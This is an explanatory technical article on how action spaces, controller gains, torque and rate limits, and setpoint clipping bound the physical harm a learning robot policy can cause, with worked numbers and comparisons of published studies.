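# Action spaces and actuation limits for safe robot learning

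## What happens between a policy's output and the robot's motion?

Reinforcement learning teaches a machine a task through trial and error. Several times a second, the robot's computer passes sensor readings to a learned function called the policy. The policy returns an action, which is a short list of numbers that determines what the motors do next. Another number, the reward, scores the result. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that bring more reward.

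Two design choices, the action space and the actuation limits, govern how much physical harm a policy's output can cause. The action space is the set of permitted actions and what they command, such as joint torques, joint velocities or small displacements of the gripper. Actuation limits are bounds on force, speed, position and rate of change that software or hardware imposes on commands before they reach the motors. Engineers use both to stop a robot from damaging itself or its surroundings, or injuring a bystander, while it is learning.

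A robot can break early in training, because the algorithm finds out which actions work by adding random variation to the policy's output, called exploration. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, starts with 5,000 random steps in one common implementation. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, cut that to 2,000 for a small four-legged robot, partly to spare the hardware, and the robot learned about as well. It still moved at random for about four minutes. While developing the robot, they saw worn foot tips, a fractured hip cover, cracked leg housings and worn plastic gears, and one leg broke during a learning run, possibly because of a missing screw. This damage occurred even though the robot weighs only 1.2 kg and its joint limits prevent self-collision. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes large-scale random exploration as impractical for physical robots in general,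 because it is dangerous, trials are slow, resets are burdensome and equipment wears out.

An action's physical effect depends on everything that happens to it after it leaves the policy. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays video games by moving a real joystick. Its policy had a very restricted action space of eighteen actions, each of which sent the motors to preset positions, but the joystick still wore out in ordinary use. The team traced the damage to the motors' own position controller, whose settings made every move jerky, and fixed the problem with gentler settings.

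### From a number to a torque

In *Same Label, Different Interface*, Sangwan and Zhang (2026) list in order the steps between a policy's output and the robot's motion for a simulated Franka Panda, a research arm with seven joints. In their main setup, each action commands a small change in joint angle.

1. The policy proposes a number for each joint, drawn from a bell curve, so it can have any size. Software clips it to between -1 and 1: a proposal of 1.7 becomes 1.
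2. A filter blends the new number with the previous filtered one, here at 20% new to 80% old, which softens sudden changes.
3. The software multiplies the result by the action scale, about 0.034 radians (2 degrees), to turn a bare number into a physical displacement.
4. It adds that displacement to the joint's present angle. The sum is the setpoint, the angle that the joint should reach.
5. The setpoint then stays fixed until the next decision, a fifteenth of a second later.
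6. Meanwhile the low-level controller compares the setpoint with the measured angle, over and over, and computes a torque each time.
7. A final limit clips the torque to what the joint may exert: 87 Nm for the four joints nearest the base, 12 Nm for the three nearest the hand.

The sixth step uses proportional-derivative control, the workhorse of the field:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

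Here $q^*$ is the setpoint, $q$ the measured joint angle, $\dot q$ the joint's velocity and $\tau$ the torque. The first term is proportional to the error and pulls the joint towards the setpoint. The second depends on velocity, the derivative of the angle, and brakes the motion. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) explains that the joint behaves as if a virtual spring and damper tied it to the setpoint, which is why $K_p$ is called the stiffness and $K_d$ the damping.

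Other action spaces change the middle of this chain. If the policy commands joint velocities, the controller produces torque in proportion to the velocity error. If it commands gripper positions, the software must first convert them to joint angles or torques. If it commands torques directly, there is no setpoint or spring, and the output goes almost straight to the final limit.

### One joint, with numbers

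Take one of the four strong joints, at rest, and an action of 0.5. Leave out the filter for the moment. The action scale turns 0.5 into 0.5 × 0.034 = 0.017 radians, about one degree. With a stiffness of 80 Nm/rad the spring term gives 80 × 0.017 = 1.36 Nm, and the damping term is zero because the joint isn't moving yet. So the first torque is about 1.4 Nm, under 2% of the 87 Nm limit, which therefore has no effect. (On a physical Franka arm the robot adds whatever torque it needs to hold up its own weight.)

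The torque falls as the joint moves, and halfway to the target the spring term has dropped to 0.68 Nm. If the joint is turning at 0.17 radians a second at that point, the damping, at 4 Nm per rad/s, cancels the spring term, and the controller brakes the joint from there on. When the filter is switched back on and has no earlier action to blend in, it cuts the first action from 0.5 to 0.1, and the initial torque is 0.27 Nm.

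Even a full-strength action produces just 2.7 Nm from rest, far below the 87 Nm torque limit. The action scale multiplied by the stiffness keeps the torque low, with the limit only as a backup, but this works only if the scale is small. Sangwan and Zhang also tried a version in which a full-strength action commands a displacement equal to the distance from the joint's normal pose to the far end of its travel, about 2.9 radians for some joints. An action of 0.5 then requires 116 Nm, which the limit cuts to 87 Nm, still 64 times the torque that the same action produces with the smaller scale.

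The fourth step can cause a similar problem. Sangwan and Zhang compute the setpoint from the measured angle at every decision, so if something blocks the joint, repeating an action of 0.5 keeps the torque at 1.36 Nm. Designers can instead add each displacement to the previous setpoint, an option that Bronars and colleagues include among the settings they tune. Repeating the same action then moves a blocked joint's setpoint further from its measured angle with each decision. The torque rises by 1.36 Nm each time and reaches the motor's full 87 Nm after 64 decisions (a little over four seconds).

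On the physical arm, even the harmless 1.36 Nm can cause a fault if it is applied too quickly. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* caps the rate of change of torque at 1,000 Nm per second, or 1 Nm per control cycle, and the robot aborts the motion if a command exceeds the cap. A jump from zero to 1.36 Nm within one cycle exceeds it, so a filter or rate limiter has to spread the increase over more than one cycle.

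### Why the policy is slow and the controller fast

Most real setups run the policy much more slowly than the controller. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for reinforcement learning on physical arms, uses 10 policy decisions a second and 1,000 controller cycles a second, so each decision spans 100 cycles. *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used 20 decisions and 500 cycles a second, and moved the setpoint gradually from one decision to the next instead of letting it jump. *USER* (2026) uses the same rates as *SERL* on its Franka arm, but runs the controller at 200 cycles a second on a cheaper arm.

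The policy is slow partly because camera images take time to arrive and be processed. In the setup of *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), images reach the computer after about 30 milliseconds, and processing and the neural network add 5 each. When the network took 60 milliseconds instead, the robot jittered and did much worse. Frequent decisions also make learning harder, because the algorithm has to work out which of them earned the reward. A ten-second task contains 100 decisions at 10 a second and 10,000 at 1,000 a second. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) describes the trade-off between this credit assignment problem and the finer control that comes from each decision shaping less of the motion.

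The controller has to run fast to keep the arm stable. It holds the torque constant between cycles while the joint keeps moving, so the virtual spring's force depends on where the joint was a moment ago. When the joint rebounds, this outdated torque pushes it back slightly too hard, and the spring returns more energy than it absorbed. The surplus grows with the spring's stiffness and the time between cycles. If friction and damping can't absorb it all, the arm oscillates.

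Aiple and Schiele (2016), in *Pushing the limits of the CyberGrasp for haptic rendering*, measured the effect on a force-feedback glove. They dropped a 500-gram weight 7 cm, had the motor catch it like a spring, and raised the stiffness until the weight bounced without settling. The stiffest stable catch was 1,374 N/m at 90 cycles a second, 18,936 N/m at 1,000 and 50,004 N/m at 2,000. The same effect occurs in robots. *KPI* (2026), which presents a controller for humanoids, reports oscillations when the robot's main computer ran the whole feedback law. Moving part of the damping into the faster electronics at each motor stopped them.

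The gap between the two rates affects safety. At 10 decisions a second, a gripper moving at half a metre a second covers 5 cm before the policy can respond. If it hits a table in that interval, only the low-level controller can reduce the force of the impact. This is why Luo and colleagues require the controller to be safe enough for the policy to send it random actions.

### The restrictions and the harms they address

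Engineers can intervene at almost every step of the chain. The table gives the main options.

| Restriction | How it works | Harm it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Action bound and action scale | Cap the physical size of one action, such as 2 cm or 0.034 radians per decision. | Sudden lunges and the fast impacts that follow |
| Torque or force limit | Clips the torque that reaches a motor, or the force that the controller may request. | Excessive contact force, overheated motors |
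| Low stiffness, or a cap on the distance between setpoint and robot | Keeps the virtual spring weak or short, so that it can't pull hard. | Excessive contact force |
| Speed limit | Caps the velocity of the joints or the gripper. | Fast impacts |
| Joint limits and workspace box | Keep joint angles within a range, or the end effector within a region of space. | Leaving the work area, hitting the table, the cameras or the arm's own end stops |
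| Rate limit | Caps how fast a command may change from one cycle to the next. | Jolts, worn gears |
| Action smoothing | Suppresses rapid changes through a filter or through training. | Vibration, wear, overheating |
| Energy limit | Keeps account of the energy that the controller puts into the robot and cuts it off at a budget. | Growing oscillations, violent contact |
| Bounded correction | Lets the policy make only small changes to the output of an existing controller. | Wild behaviour early in training |
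| Constraint filter | Replaces an unsafe command with a nearby one that satisfies stated constraints. | Any harm that an engineer can write down as a constraint, such as a collision |

Real systems combine several of these. For a peg-insertion task, *USER* combines a compliant controller with a workspace box with limits of 5, 5 and 10 cm along the three axes. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes an arm whose software scales every rotation command to a tenth of its size and then clips it at 0.25 radians, because exploration noise shook the gripper and large rotations caused controller errors.

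Systems also differ in what happens when the robot reaches a limit. Clipping lets the robot continue with a smaller command. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system in which AI coding agents run robot experiments, counts any breach of the safe region as a failed trial and resets the scene. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026), a trial on the physical robot likewise ends when the gripper leaves its work area.

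### Limits on commands and limits on events

Most of these restrictions apply to commands, and the robot's motion can differ from what was commanded. Suppose a workspace box keeps every setpoint inside a safe region, and the controller holds one of them with the stiffness of 80 Nm/rad from the example. Someone leans on the gripper, 80 cm from the joint, with a force of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. This applies a torque of 8 Nm, which turns the joint by 0.1 radians and moves the gripper 8 cm. The gripper may now be well outside the box even though every setpoint was inside it. Overshoot or a heavy payload can also carry the gripper outside the box.

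A torque limit is closer to the physics because it bounds what the motor does, but motor torque is not the same as contact force. The two rise together when an arm presses slowly against a surface. In a fast collision, the contact force also depends on the momentum the arm has already built up, and a low torque limit only makes the arm take longer to reach a given speed.

The alternative is to measure what is happening and react. In Javed and colleagues' joystick robot, a fast loop monitors the electric current in each motor. If it passes a threshold, the loop sets the motor's target to its present position and switches off its torque for a millisecond. This works whatever command caused the surge, but only once the surge has begun, and it depends on the accuracy of the measurement. Franka arms stop when the estimated external force passes a threshold that the user sets, but Franka Robotics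 warns that the estimate can be inaccurate during high acceleration, so an abrupt movement through empty air may trigger a stop. The company also states in its documentation that these monitoring features "do not guarantee any safety to the user". One of them detects when the arm is approaching its own body, but an arm under direct torque commands at full speed may still hit itself.

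## Which quantity should the policy command?

A low-level controller holds one quantity close to its setpoint and lets the others vary. Under velocity control, for instance, a joint turns at roughly the commanded speed, but the controller doesn't regulate its position. The choice of quantity therefore affects how large an effect a random or mistaken action can have. In comparisons on physical arms, joint velocities and small changes in joint angle have worked best so far, and torques have caused the most problems. But the action scale and the controller's settings can matter as much as the choice of quantity, and only some of the comparisons measured safety.

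### Five control laws

The table gives a typical control law for each option, leaving out the torque that holds up the arm's own weight. An asterisk marks a setpoint, $x$ is the gripper's pose (its position and orientation), and $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that maps joint velocities to gripper velocities. Its transpose maps a force at the gripper to joint torques.

| The policy commands | Control law | What happens if the last setpoint stays in force |
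|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | $\tau = \tau^*$ | The joint keeps accelerating. |
| Joint velocity | $\tau = K_v(\dot q^* - \dot q)$ | The joint keeps turning at the same speed. |
| Joint position | $\tau = K_p(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot q$ | The joint moves to the setpoint and stops. |
| End-effector pose | Software converts $x^*$ into joint angles $q^*$, then applies the law for joint position. | The gripper moves to the pose and stops. |
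| End-effector impedance | $\tau = J^T\,[K(x^* - x) - D\,\dot x]$ | The gripper moves to the pose and stops, but gives way if something pushes it. |

The last two options can take the same command, but one places the virtual spring at each joint and the other places it between the gripper and its target. In variable impedance control, the policy also chooses the stiffness $K$ and damping $D$, which creates additional stability problems.

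In free space, random torques are the most troublesome, because nothing slows the joint down. If a frictionless joint with an inertia of 1 kg·m² receives a new random torque between -2.7 and 2.7 Nm fifteen times a second, each torque changes its speed a little, and the changes add up. After 100 decisions, or about seven seconds, the joint typically turns at 1 rad/s, and its typical speed keeps growing. Random velocity commands can't build up speed like this. In Sangwan and Zhang's simulated arm, a full-strength velocity action commands about 0.51 rad/s, and the joint turns no faster than that however long the random actions continue.

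Random joint position commands can be violent or harmless, depending on their range. If the actions cover a joint's entire travel of nearly 6 radians, two successive random setpoints are almost 2 radians apart on average. With a stiffness of 80 Nm/rad, any error above 1.1 radians drives the motor to its 87 Nm limit, so the arm thrashes. If each action can move the setpoint at most 0.034 radians from the present angle, the arm only trembles.

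Small random changes in gripper pose usually have a mild effect too, except near a singularity. A singularity is a posture in which the gripper can't move in some direction, such as when the arm is stretched out straight. Suppose an arm has two 40 cm links. Pulling the gripper in by 2 cm requires the elbow to turn about 4 degrees if it starts at a right angle, but 26 degrees if the arm starts straight, and the software will command that 26-degree turn within a single decision.

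The ranking changes when the robot is in contact with something. Martín-Martín and colleagues argue that torque commands are safer than position or velocity commands in contact-rich tasks, because the commanded torque limits the force. This is right for slow pushing, where a torque of 2.7 Nm presses with at most 3.4 N at a point 80 cm from the joint. A blocked velocity controller produces a torque of $K_v\,\dot q^*$, which for Sangwan and Zhang's strong joints is about 20 Nm, or 25 N at the same point. Their position controller, whose full-strength action covers the same distance per decision, produces only 2.7 Nm. But this argument does not cover fast collisions, where the speed a torque policy has built up adds to the force.

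A policy can also stall, perhaps because a camera image arrives late or the program crashes. If the last command was a torque of 2.7 Nm and it stays applied, the example joint reaches the Franka arm's rated speed of 2.175 rad/s in 0.8 seconds. If the last command was a velocity of 0.51 rad/s, a gripper 80 cm from the joint keeps moving at 41 cm per second. Torque and velocity systems therefore need a timer that stops the arm when new commands stop arriving. Commanding zero torque isn't enough, because the arm would coast. Under position control, the gripper finishes its last step of less than 3 cm and stops, unless the software responds to the stall by repeating the last action instead of holding the last setpoint, since every repeat adds another increment.

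### Simulated comparisons favoured end-effector impedance

Early work on deep reinforcement learning often had the policy command torques directly, on the theory that the network should learn everything else. *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (Peng and van de Panne, 2017) compared torques, simulated muscle activations, joint angles and joint velocities as actions for simulated characters that move in a plane. Policies learned faster and were more robust with the action spaces that had built-in feedback than with torques.

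Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma (2019), in *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks*, ran a similar test on a simulated seven-joint Kuka arm. The arm had to hammer a nail, insert a peg with 2 mm of clearance and push a narrow block without toppling it. They compared four action spaces: torque, joint position, end-effector impedance, and joint position with inverse dynamics, which uses a model of the arm to compute the torque needed for a desired acceleration. They tested each combination of task and action space with two learning algorithms.

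Policies that commanded end-effector impedance learned fastest in all six comparisons. With one algorithm, they mastered hammering in 110,000 decisions, while torque policies took 450,000. At ten decisions a second, that is about 3 hours of motion compared with 12.5. In the pushing task with the other algorithm, torque policies hadn't succeeded after 5 million decisions. Varin and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to compliance, since a soft touch keeps the block upright, and partly to a match between actions and rewards. The reward for inserting a peg depends on the position of its tip, which an end-effector policy can command directly, while a joint-space policy has to learn which joint angles produce that position.

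They also observed, but did not measure, that torque policies moved aggressively and hit their surroundings in a seemingly uncontrolled way. This happened even after they had helped these policies considerably by scaling the torques to the mass each joint carries and switching off or compensating for gravity.

Martín-Martín and colleagues did measure physical effects. On a simulated Panda arm they compared torque, velocity, position and variable impedance at the joints with end-effector impedance at low, medium, high and learned stiffness. They trained five policies per space on each of three tasks:

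- **Following a path through the air.** Every space succeeded except joint torque and low-stiffness end-effector control.
- **Opening a door.** End-effector control at medium, high or learned stiffness came close to 100% success. Joint velocity reached up to 75% but often ran into joint limits, and the other joint-level spaces failed. High stiffness earned less reward than medium because it pulled harder on the door.
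- **Wiping a table whose height the policy didn't know.** Learned end-effector stiffness wiped the most and pressed with 28 N on average, under the arm's 40 N payload. Policies in the other spaces pressed harder or too lightly to wipe.

Martín-Martín and colleagues later added a penalty for energy use to the path task. Among the end-effector options, only learned stiffness consistently saved energy and still completed the path, while medium and high fixed stiffness became unstable. The comparison between joint and end-effector spaces is weaker because the joint-space policies could move further in each decision. They attribute the difference in energy savings to this mismatch, which may also have affected the contact forces.

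They then ran their best wiping policy on a physical arm, where it cleaned a whiteboard in 8 of 10 trials. In one of the two failures, the arm moved abruptly and triggered its safety stop. They didn't test the other action spaces on the physical arm.

### Physical arms favoured joint velocity

Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, filled this gap by training over 250 policies across 13 action spaces. The policies learned to reach a point and to push a box with a simulated Franka arm. The researchers then ran the best three policies for each space and task on the physical arm. They also counted how often the commands broke the robot's motion limits, such as those on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The table shows six of the spaces.

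| Action space | Success in reaching, physical arm | Success in pushing, physical arm | Decisions that broke a motion limit, pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position, whole range | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Joint position, increments from the measured angle | 86% | 48% | 98% |
| Joint velocity | 100% | 90% | 66% |
| Joint torque | 64% | not run | 89% |
| End-effector position | 25% | 57% | 92% |
| End-effector velocity | 43% | 73% | 93% |

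Aljalbout and colleagues never tested the torque policies on pushing a real box. They tried penalties and a higher decision rate, but every policy was too jerky or aggressive to run near a table without damaging the robot.

Policies that commanded joint velocity succeeded most often, but two thirds of their decisions in the pushing task broke a limit. On the physical arm, these commands passed through a filter and a rate limiter before reaching the motors. Policies whose actions made small changes to the previous end-effector velocity command broke limits in only 6% of decisions and still succeeded in 74% of pushing trials.

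Azimi and colleagues repeated the comparison for policies that use a wrist camera. They tested four action spaces on a physical Franka arm, with 12 trials each for picking up a block and 10 each for pushing it. In simulation, all four policies had succeeded at picking at least 98% of the time. On the physical arm, the joint-velocity and joint-increment policies each succeeded in all 12 picking trials. The pose-velocity policy succeeded in none, because it drifted into unstable postures or left the workspace. The pose-increment policy often dragged the block towards the robot's base before lifting it, and succeeded in only 5 trials even with a limit on how close the gripper could come to the base.

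### Why the studies disagree about end-effector control

Much of the disagreement comes from the move to a physical robot. In Aljalbout and colleagues' simulations, end-effector velocity was the best of the 13 action spaces, which agrees with the earlier studies. It fell behind joint velocity only on the physical arm.

To find out why, they recorded the policies' actions on the physical arm, replayed them in simulation and compared the joint angles. The simulated and physical angles differed by 0.03 radians for joint velocity, 0.35 for end-effector velocity and 0.52 for torque. Torque control has no feedback to correct for errors in the simulator's physics. End-effector control has feedback, but adds a loop that behaves differently in simulation and on the robot.

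The studies also used different low-level controllers. Varin et al. and Martín-Martín et al. computed torques from the error in the gripper's pose, using a model of the arm's dynamics. Aljalbout et al. and Azimi et al. converted each gripper command into joint commands. Azimi et al. suggest that small errors in the assumed lengths of the arm's links make this conversion produce wrong joint targets. Near singularities, the conversion also produces abrupt joint commands, which simulated motors can follow but real ones, with friction and delays, may not. The whiteboard result, which comes from a single policy, suggests that end-effector control can transfer from simulation to a real robot when the controller computes torques directly.

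The evidence from physical arms is also limited because the policies had learned in simulation. A policy that learns on the arm itself is exposed to the real link lengths and friction from its first action, and can adapt to them. These experiments do not show that end-effector control would do badly for such a policy.

End-effector commands also transfer better between robots. When Martín-Martín and colleagues moved policies from the simulated Panda to a simulated Sawyer, an arm with different proportions, the end-effector policies kept part of their skill and the joint-space policies failed. The same joint angles put the end effector in different places on the two arms, while "2 cm to the left" describes the same motion on both.

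### Absolute or incremental commands

A position command can specify an absolute position ("go to 0.8 radians") or a change in position ("add 0.02 radians"). In Aljalbout and colleagues' reaching task, switching from absolute positions to changes raised the physical arm's success rate from 6% to 86%. They had scaled the absolute commands to the joint's whole range, so the policy could command a movement that the arm couldn't finish before the next command. They found that action spaces with a smaller gap between commanded and achieved values transferred better from simulation to the physical arm, probably because simulated and real arms respond differently to a target they can't reach in time.

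The increment can be added to the measured joint angle or to the previous setpoint. In the pushing task, starting from the previous setpoint gave smoother commands, with 3% of decisions breaking a motion limit, compared with 98% when starting from the measured angle. But it succeeded less often (36% against 48%), and it makes a blocked joint push harder with each repeated action.

The largest comparison of absolute and incremental commands comes from imitation learning, in which a network copies human demonstrations rather than exploring at random. In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained more than 500 models and ran over 13,000 trials on physical robots. With the more expressive of their two network types, task performance scores averaged 88 for joint increments, 83 for end-effector increments, 80 for absolute joint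 positions and 72 for absolute end-effector poses. Increments also scored higher with the simpler network, and in nearly every individual comparison. End-effector commands matched or beat joint commands when the team trained on two kinds of robot at once or adapted a large pretrained model, which is consistent with the earlier result on transfer between arms.

Their policies predict a whole sequence of actions, called a chunk, before taking a new observation. Each action in the chunk can be defined as a change from the previous action or as a displacement from the robot's position at the start of the chunk. With the first definition, errors add up along the sequence, and for 30 actions the total error can reach about 19 times the prediction error. The second definition avoids this accumulation and scored around 10 percentage points higher on average. It is less of a safety measure, though,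 because the last action in the chunk may legitimately describe a full second of movement, and any limit on its size has to be loose enough to allow that.

### Few of the comparisons measured safety

Feng and colleagues measured progress on the task, and Sangwan and Zhang measured success. Varin and colleagues measured learning speed and also remarked on aggressive torque policies. Only three of the manipulation studies measured something closer to safety. Martín-Martín and colleagues recorded contact force and energy in simulation, Aljalbout and colleagues counted violations of motion limits, and Azimi and colleagues measured jerk and collisions on a physical arm.

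Smoother motion can come with more collisions. In Azimi and colleagues' pushing task, joint velocity had the lowest jerk, at 14 m/s³ against 24 for joint increments. But it also had a median of 8 collisions per trial, mostly forceful contact with the edges of the block, while joint increments had none. This was partly because the joint-velocity policy pushed the block four times as far and so had more opportunities to hit it. Azimi and colleagues had also lowered the stiffness of the joint-increment controller to stop vibrations, and they attribute the gentler contact to that setting.

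None of these manipulation studies let a policy learn by trial and error on a physical arm, so none directly measured the damage that early exploration does in each action space. The closest substitute is Azimi and colleagues' count of collisions with the floor during simulated training. Policies that commanded joint velocity had the fewest collisions at the end of training, but by then the policies had stopped acting at random.

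### What a label such as "position control" leaves open

Joint position, joint velocity and torque are more alike than their names suggest. Suppose the controller updates only once per decision, and each position setpoint is the measured angle plus an increment $S_P\,a$, where $a$ is the action and $S_P$ the action scale. The position error is then exactly $S_P\,a$, and the law for joint position becomes

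$$\tau = K_p S_P\,a - K_d\,\dot q.$$

For a velocity command of $S_V\,a$ radians per decision, with $\Delta t$ seconds between decisions, the law is

$$\tau = \frac{K_v S_V}{\Delta t}\,a - K_v\,\dot q.$$

Both are torque commands with damping, but they differ in the torque per unit of action and the strength of the damping. The Lamarr Institute's *Action Space Design*, a summary of research on robot motor skills, draws the same connection and describes the controller as a last layer of the policy's network. A torque policy that observes the joint's angle and velocity could in principle learn this layer.

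The choice of space still affects learning. In *Action Space Design in Reinforcement Learning for Robot Motor Skills*, Eßer, Margolis and colleagues (2025) investigated why, using a four-legged robot, a robot with wheels and legs, and a suite of simulated tasks. They found that much of the effect came from how the policy behaves before training and from what happens between its decisions. An untrained network typically produces outputs near zero, so a legged robot starts exploring on its feet if zero means "stay in the standing pose", but collapses if it means "no torque".

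The best choice depends on the machine. The two physical robot designs showed opposite trends for the same locomotion goal, and the Lamarr Institute recommends position control for joints that should stay near a particular angle and torque control for continuous rotation. Good policies could also move from one action space to another with similar results after further training. For safety, the choice matters most early in training, because the action space strongly influences the first random movements even where it makes little difference to what the robot can eventually do.

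Sangwan and Zhang tested how much performance can vary between interfaces with the same label by changing one part of the interface at a time. They trained ten policies for each of five interfaces on three simulated assembly tasks: inserting a peg, meshing gears and threading a nut. They first changed the action scale of a position controller, comparing the usual scale of about 0.034 radians with one based on each joint's travel, which is 67 to 105 times larger. Median success, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 1.000 for the peg, 0.980 for the gears and 0.645 for the nut. In the peg task, the typical policy went from succeeding in every test scene to succeeding in none, though both versions were "joint position control". The larger scale was deliberately extreme. In a smaller check, halving or doubling the original scale caused no such drop.

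Next they removed the filter that blends each action with earlier ones. On the peg task, the number of policies that succeeded in at least half the test scenes dropped from ten to four, and median success again fell by 1.000. On the gears, all ten policies still met that threshold, but median success fell by 0.238. On the nut, it fell by 0.199, which could be due to chance. The loss of smoothing may not explain all of these drops, because removing the filter also gives the newest action five times as much immediate influence on the torque and changes the information the policy receives about its previous action.

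The third test compared position with velocity control. With the same action scale, a velocity action produced 7.5 times as much initial torque in the four strong joints as a position action. Sangwan and Zhang rescaled the velocity commands to remove this difference, which cut the top commanded speed of those joints to about 0.07 rad/s. After rescaling, the number of velocity policies that passed the halfway mark rose from six to nine on the gears and from none to four on the nut, and didn't change on the peg. Position control still did better, with a median lead of 1.000 on the peg and 0.305 on the gears. Its lead of 0.227 on the nut could be due to chance. The damping in the strong joints still differed by a factor of ten. The position controller's torque also falls between decisions as the joint approaches its setpoint, and velocity control has no equivalent.

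This result is the opposite of what Aljalbout and colleagues and Azimi and colleagues found. It comes from simulation, and Sangwan and Zhang used the same learning settings for every interface. The action scale may also explain some of the results on physical arms. In Azimi and colleagues' picking task, a full-strength joint-velocity action on the physical robot commanded 0.2 rad/s, a fifth of the scale in training. A full-strength joint increment commanded 0.06 radians in 40 milliseconds, or 1.5 rad/s. Some of the smoothness Azimi and colleagues attribute to velocity control may reflect smaller commands. Sangwan and Zhang recommend that studies publish the details that would settle such questions, including the action scale, the filter, the controller's gains, the update rates and the torque limits.

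## How does impedance control limit contact force?

In end-effector impedance control, the virtual spring and damper connect the gripper to its setpoint. Along one direction, the controller tries to produce the force

$$F = k_p\,(x^* - x) - k_d\,\dot x$$

with stiffness $k_p$ and damping $k_d$. When the gripper presses steadily against something that doesn't move, the damping term is zero, and the contact force is the stiffness times the distance between the setpoint and the gripper.

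Example code from Franka Robotics uses a stiffness of 2,000 N/m. At that value, a setpoint 1 cm below a rigid tabletop presses the gripper down with 20 N, and a setpoint 10 cm below it presses with 200 N, about the weight of a 20 kg load. So the virtual spring limits contact force only if something also limits how far it can stretch. A learning policy may stretch it by exploring at random, misestimating the height of the table from a camera image, or learning to aim below the surface because the task rewards pressure.

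### Soft springs are inaccurate

A softer spring reduces the contact force. At 200 N/m, the setpoint 10 cm below the table produces only 20 N. But every other force on the gripper displaces it ten times as far as it would with the stiff spring. If friction in the joints or a dragging cable resists with 5 N, the gripper stops 25 mm short of its setpoint instead of 2.5 mm.

One task in *SERL*, the software package for learning on physical arms, is to insert a connector into a circuit board with sub-millimetre precision. Luo and colleagues warn that an overly stiff controller might bend the connector's pins, while an overly compliant one might have trouble moving the part into position quickly.

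A policy can learn to make up for a soft spring by aiming past the target, but this brings the large forces back. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *SHaRe-RL* that low stiffness can't bound the contact force if the policy is free to issue distant setpoints. Bronars and colleagues make the related argument that when a policy reacts to the robot's state, the stiffness a person pushing on the arm would feel depends on those reactions as well as on the controller's gains. Suppose someone pushes the gripper 1 cm aside and holds it there. If the policy moves the setpoint to the gripper's new position, the spring relaxes and the arm feels limp. If it moves the setpoint 1 cm in the opposite direction, the force doubles, even though the gains are the same in both cases.

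### Clipping the setpoint in the fast loop

Luo and colleagues keep the spring stiff and limit how far it can stretch. Their controller works as follows:

1. Ten times a second, the policy outputs a change in the gripper's pose, which gives a new target.
2. The software smooths the jump from the old target to the new one.
3. Every millisecond, the low-level controller measures the gripper's pose and compares it with the smoothed target.
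4. If the two are more than a distance $\Delta$ apart, the controller replaces the target with a setpoint that is only $\Delta$ away from the gripper.
5. It computes the spring and damper forces from this nearer setpoint and converts them to joint torques.

In free space, the setpoint moves ahead and the gripper follows it. When the gripper meets a table, it stops, so the setpoint stops too, at most $\Delta$ below the surface. The controller doesn't need to detect the contact, because it measures only position. ROS Index's description of the published controller, *serl_franka_controllers*, gives the purpose as using high gains for accuracy without excess contact force.

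The table compares the options, with a clip of 5 mm in the last row.

| Controller | Displacement caused by a 5 N disturbance | Force with the target 5 cm behind a rigid surface | Force with the target 20 cm behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft spring, 200 N/m | 25 mm | 10 N | 40 N |
| Stiff spring, 2,000 N/m | 2.5 mm | 100 N | 400 N |
| Stiff spring with clip | 2.5 mm | 10 N | 10 N |

The 5 mm limit comes from the controller's example script, ROS's *test.py*, which also clips rotation at 0.04 radians. The script sets a separate limit for each direction, so an engineer could let the arm pull up harder than it pushes down. Because the axes are limited separately, the total force can exceed the limit along any one of them. If the setpoint is 5 mm away along all three axes, it is 8.7 mm away in a straight line, and the spring pulls with 17 N.

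The clip also prevents the arm from pushing harder when a task requires it. If a connector takes 20 N to seat and the clip allows 10 N, no action the policy chooses will seat it. An engineer therefore has to know roughly how much force the task requires before choosing $\Delta$.

Limiting the policy's own actions to $\Delta$ would make learning extremely slow or unstable when $\Delta$ is very small. Luo and colleagues explain that delicate parts such as circuit boards may need a $\Delta$ measured in micrometres. If each action could move the target by at most 100 micrometres, a 10 cm approach would take 1,000 decisions, or 100 seconds at ten decisions a second. Applying the clip in the fast loop instead lets the policy command several centimetres at a time.

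### How large can the force get?

Luo and colleagues also give an upper bound on the force. They write the damping term as $k_d\,\dot e$, where $e$ is the error between the gripper and the setpoint and $\dot e$ is its rate of change. The clip keeps $e$ between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, so the spring term can't exceed $k_p\Delta$. If the controller runs $f$ times a second, it can estimate $\dot e$ as the change in $e$ since the last cycle, multiplied by $f$. The largest possible change is from $-\Delta$ to $\Delta$, a distance of $2\Delta$. Adding the two terms gives

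$$|F| \le k_p\,\Delta + 2\,k_d\,\Delta f.$$

As an illustration, suppose the stiffness is 2,000 N/m and the damping is 89 N·s/m, which would bring a 1 kg mass to rest at the setpoint without overshoot. With a clip of 5 mm and 1,000 cycles a second, the spring term is 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 N and the damping term is 2 × 89 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 890 N. The force bound is their sum, 900 N, which is too high to protect a circuit board.

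A force of 890 N would arise only if the error swung from one extreme to the other within a millisecond, a speed of 10 m/s. The arm can't move that fast. At the Franka's rated joint speed of 2.175 rad/s, a gripper 80 cm from the joint moves at about 1.7 m/s. The swing would have to come from the target, for example if the policy commanded 5 cm to the left and then, one decision later, 5 cm to the right.

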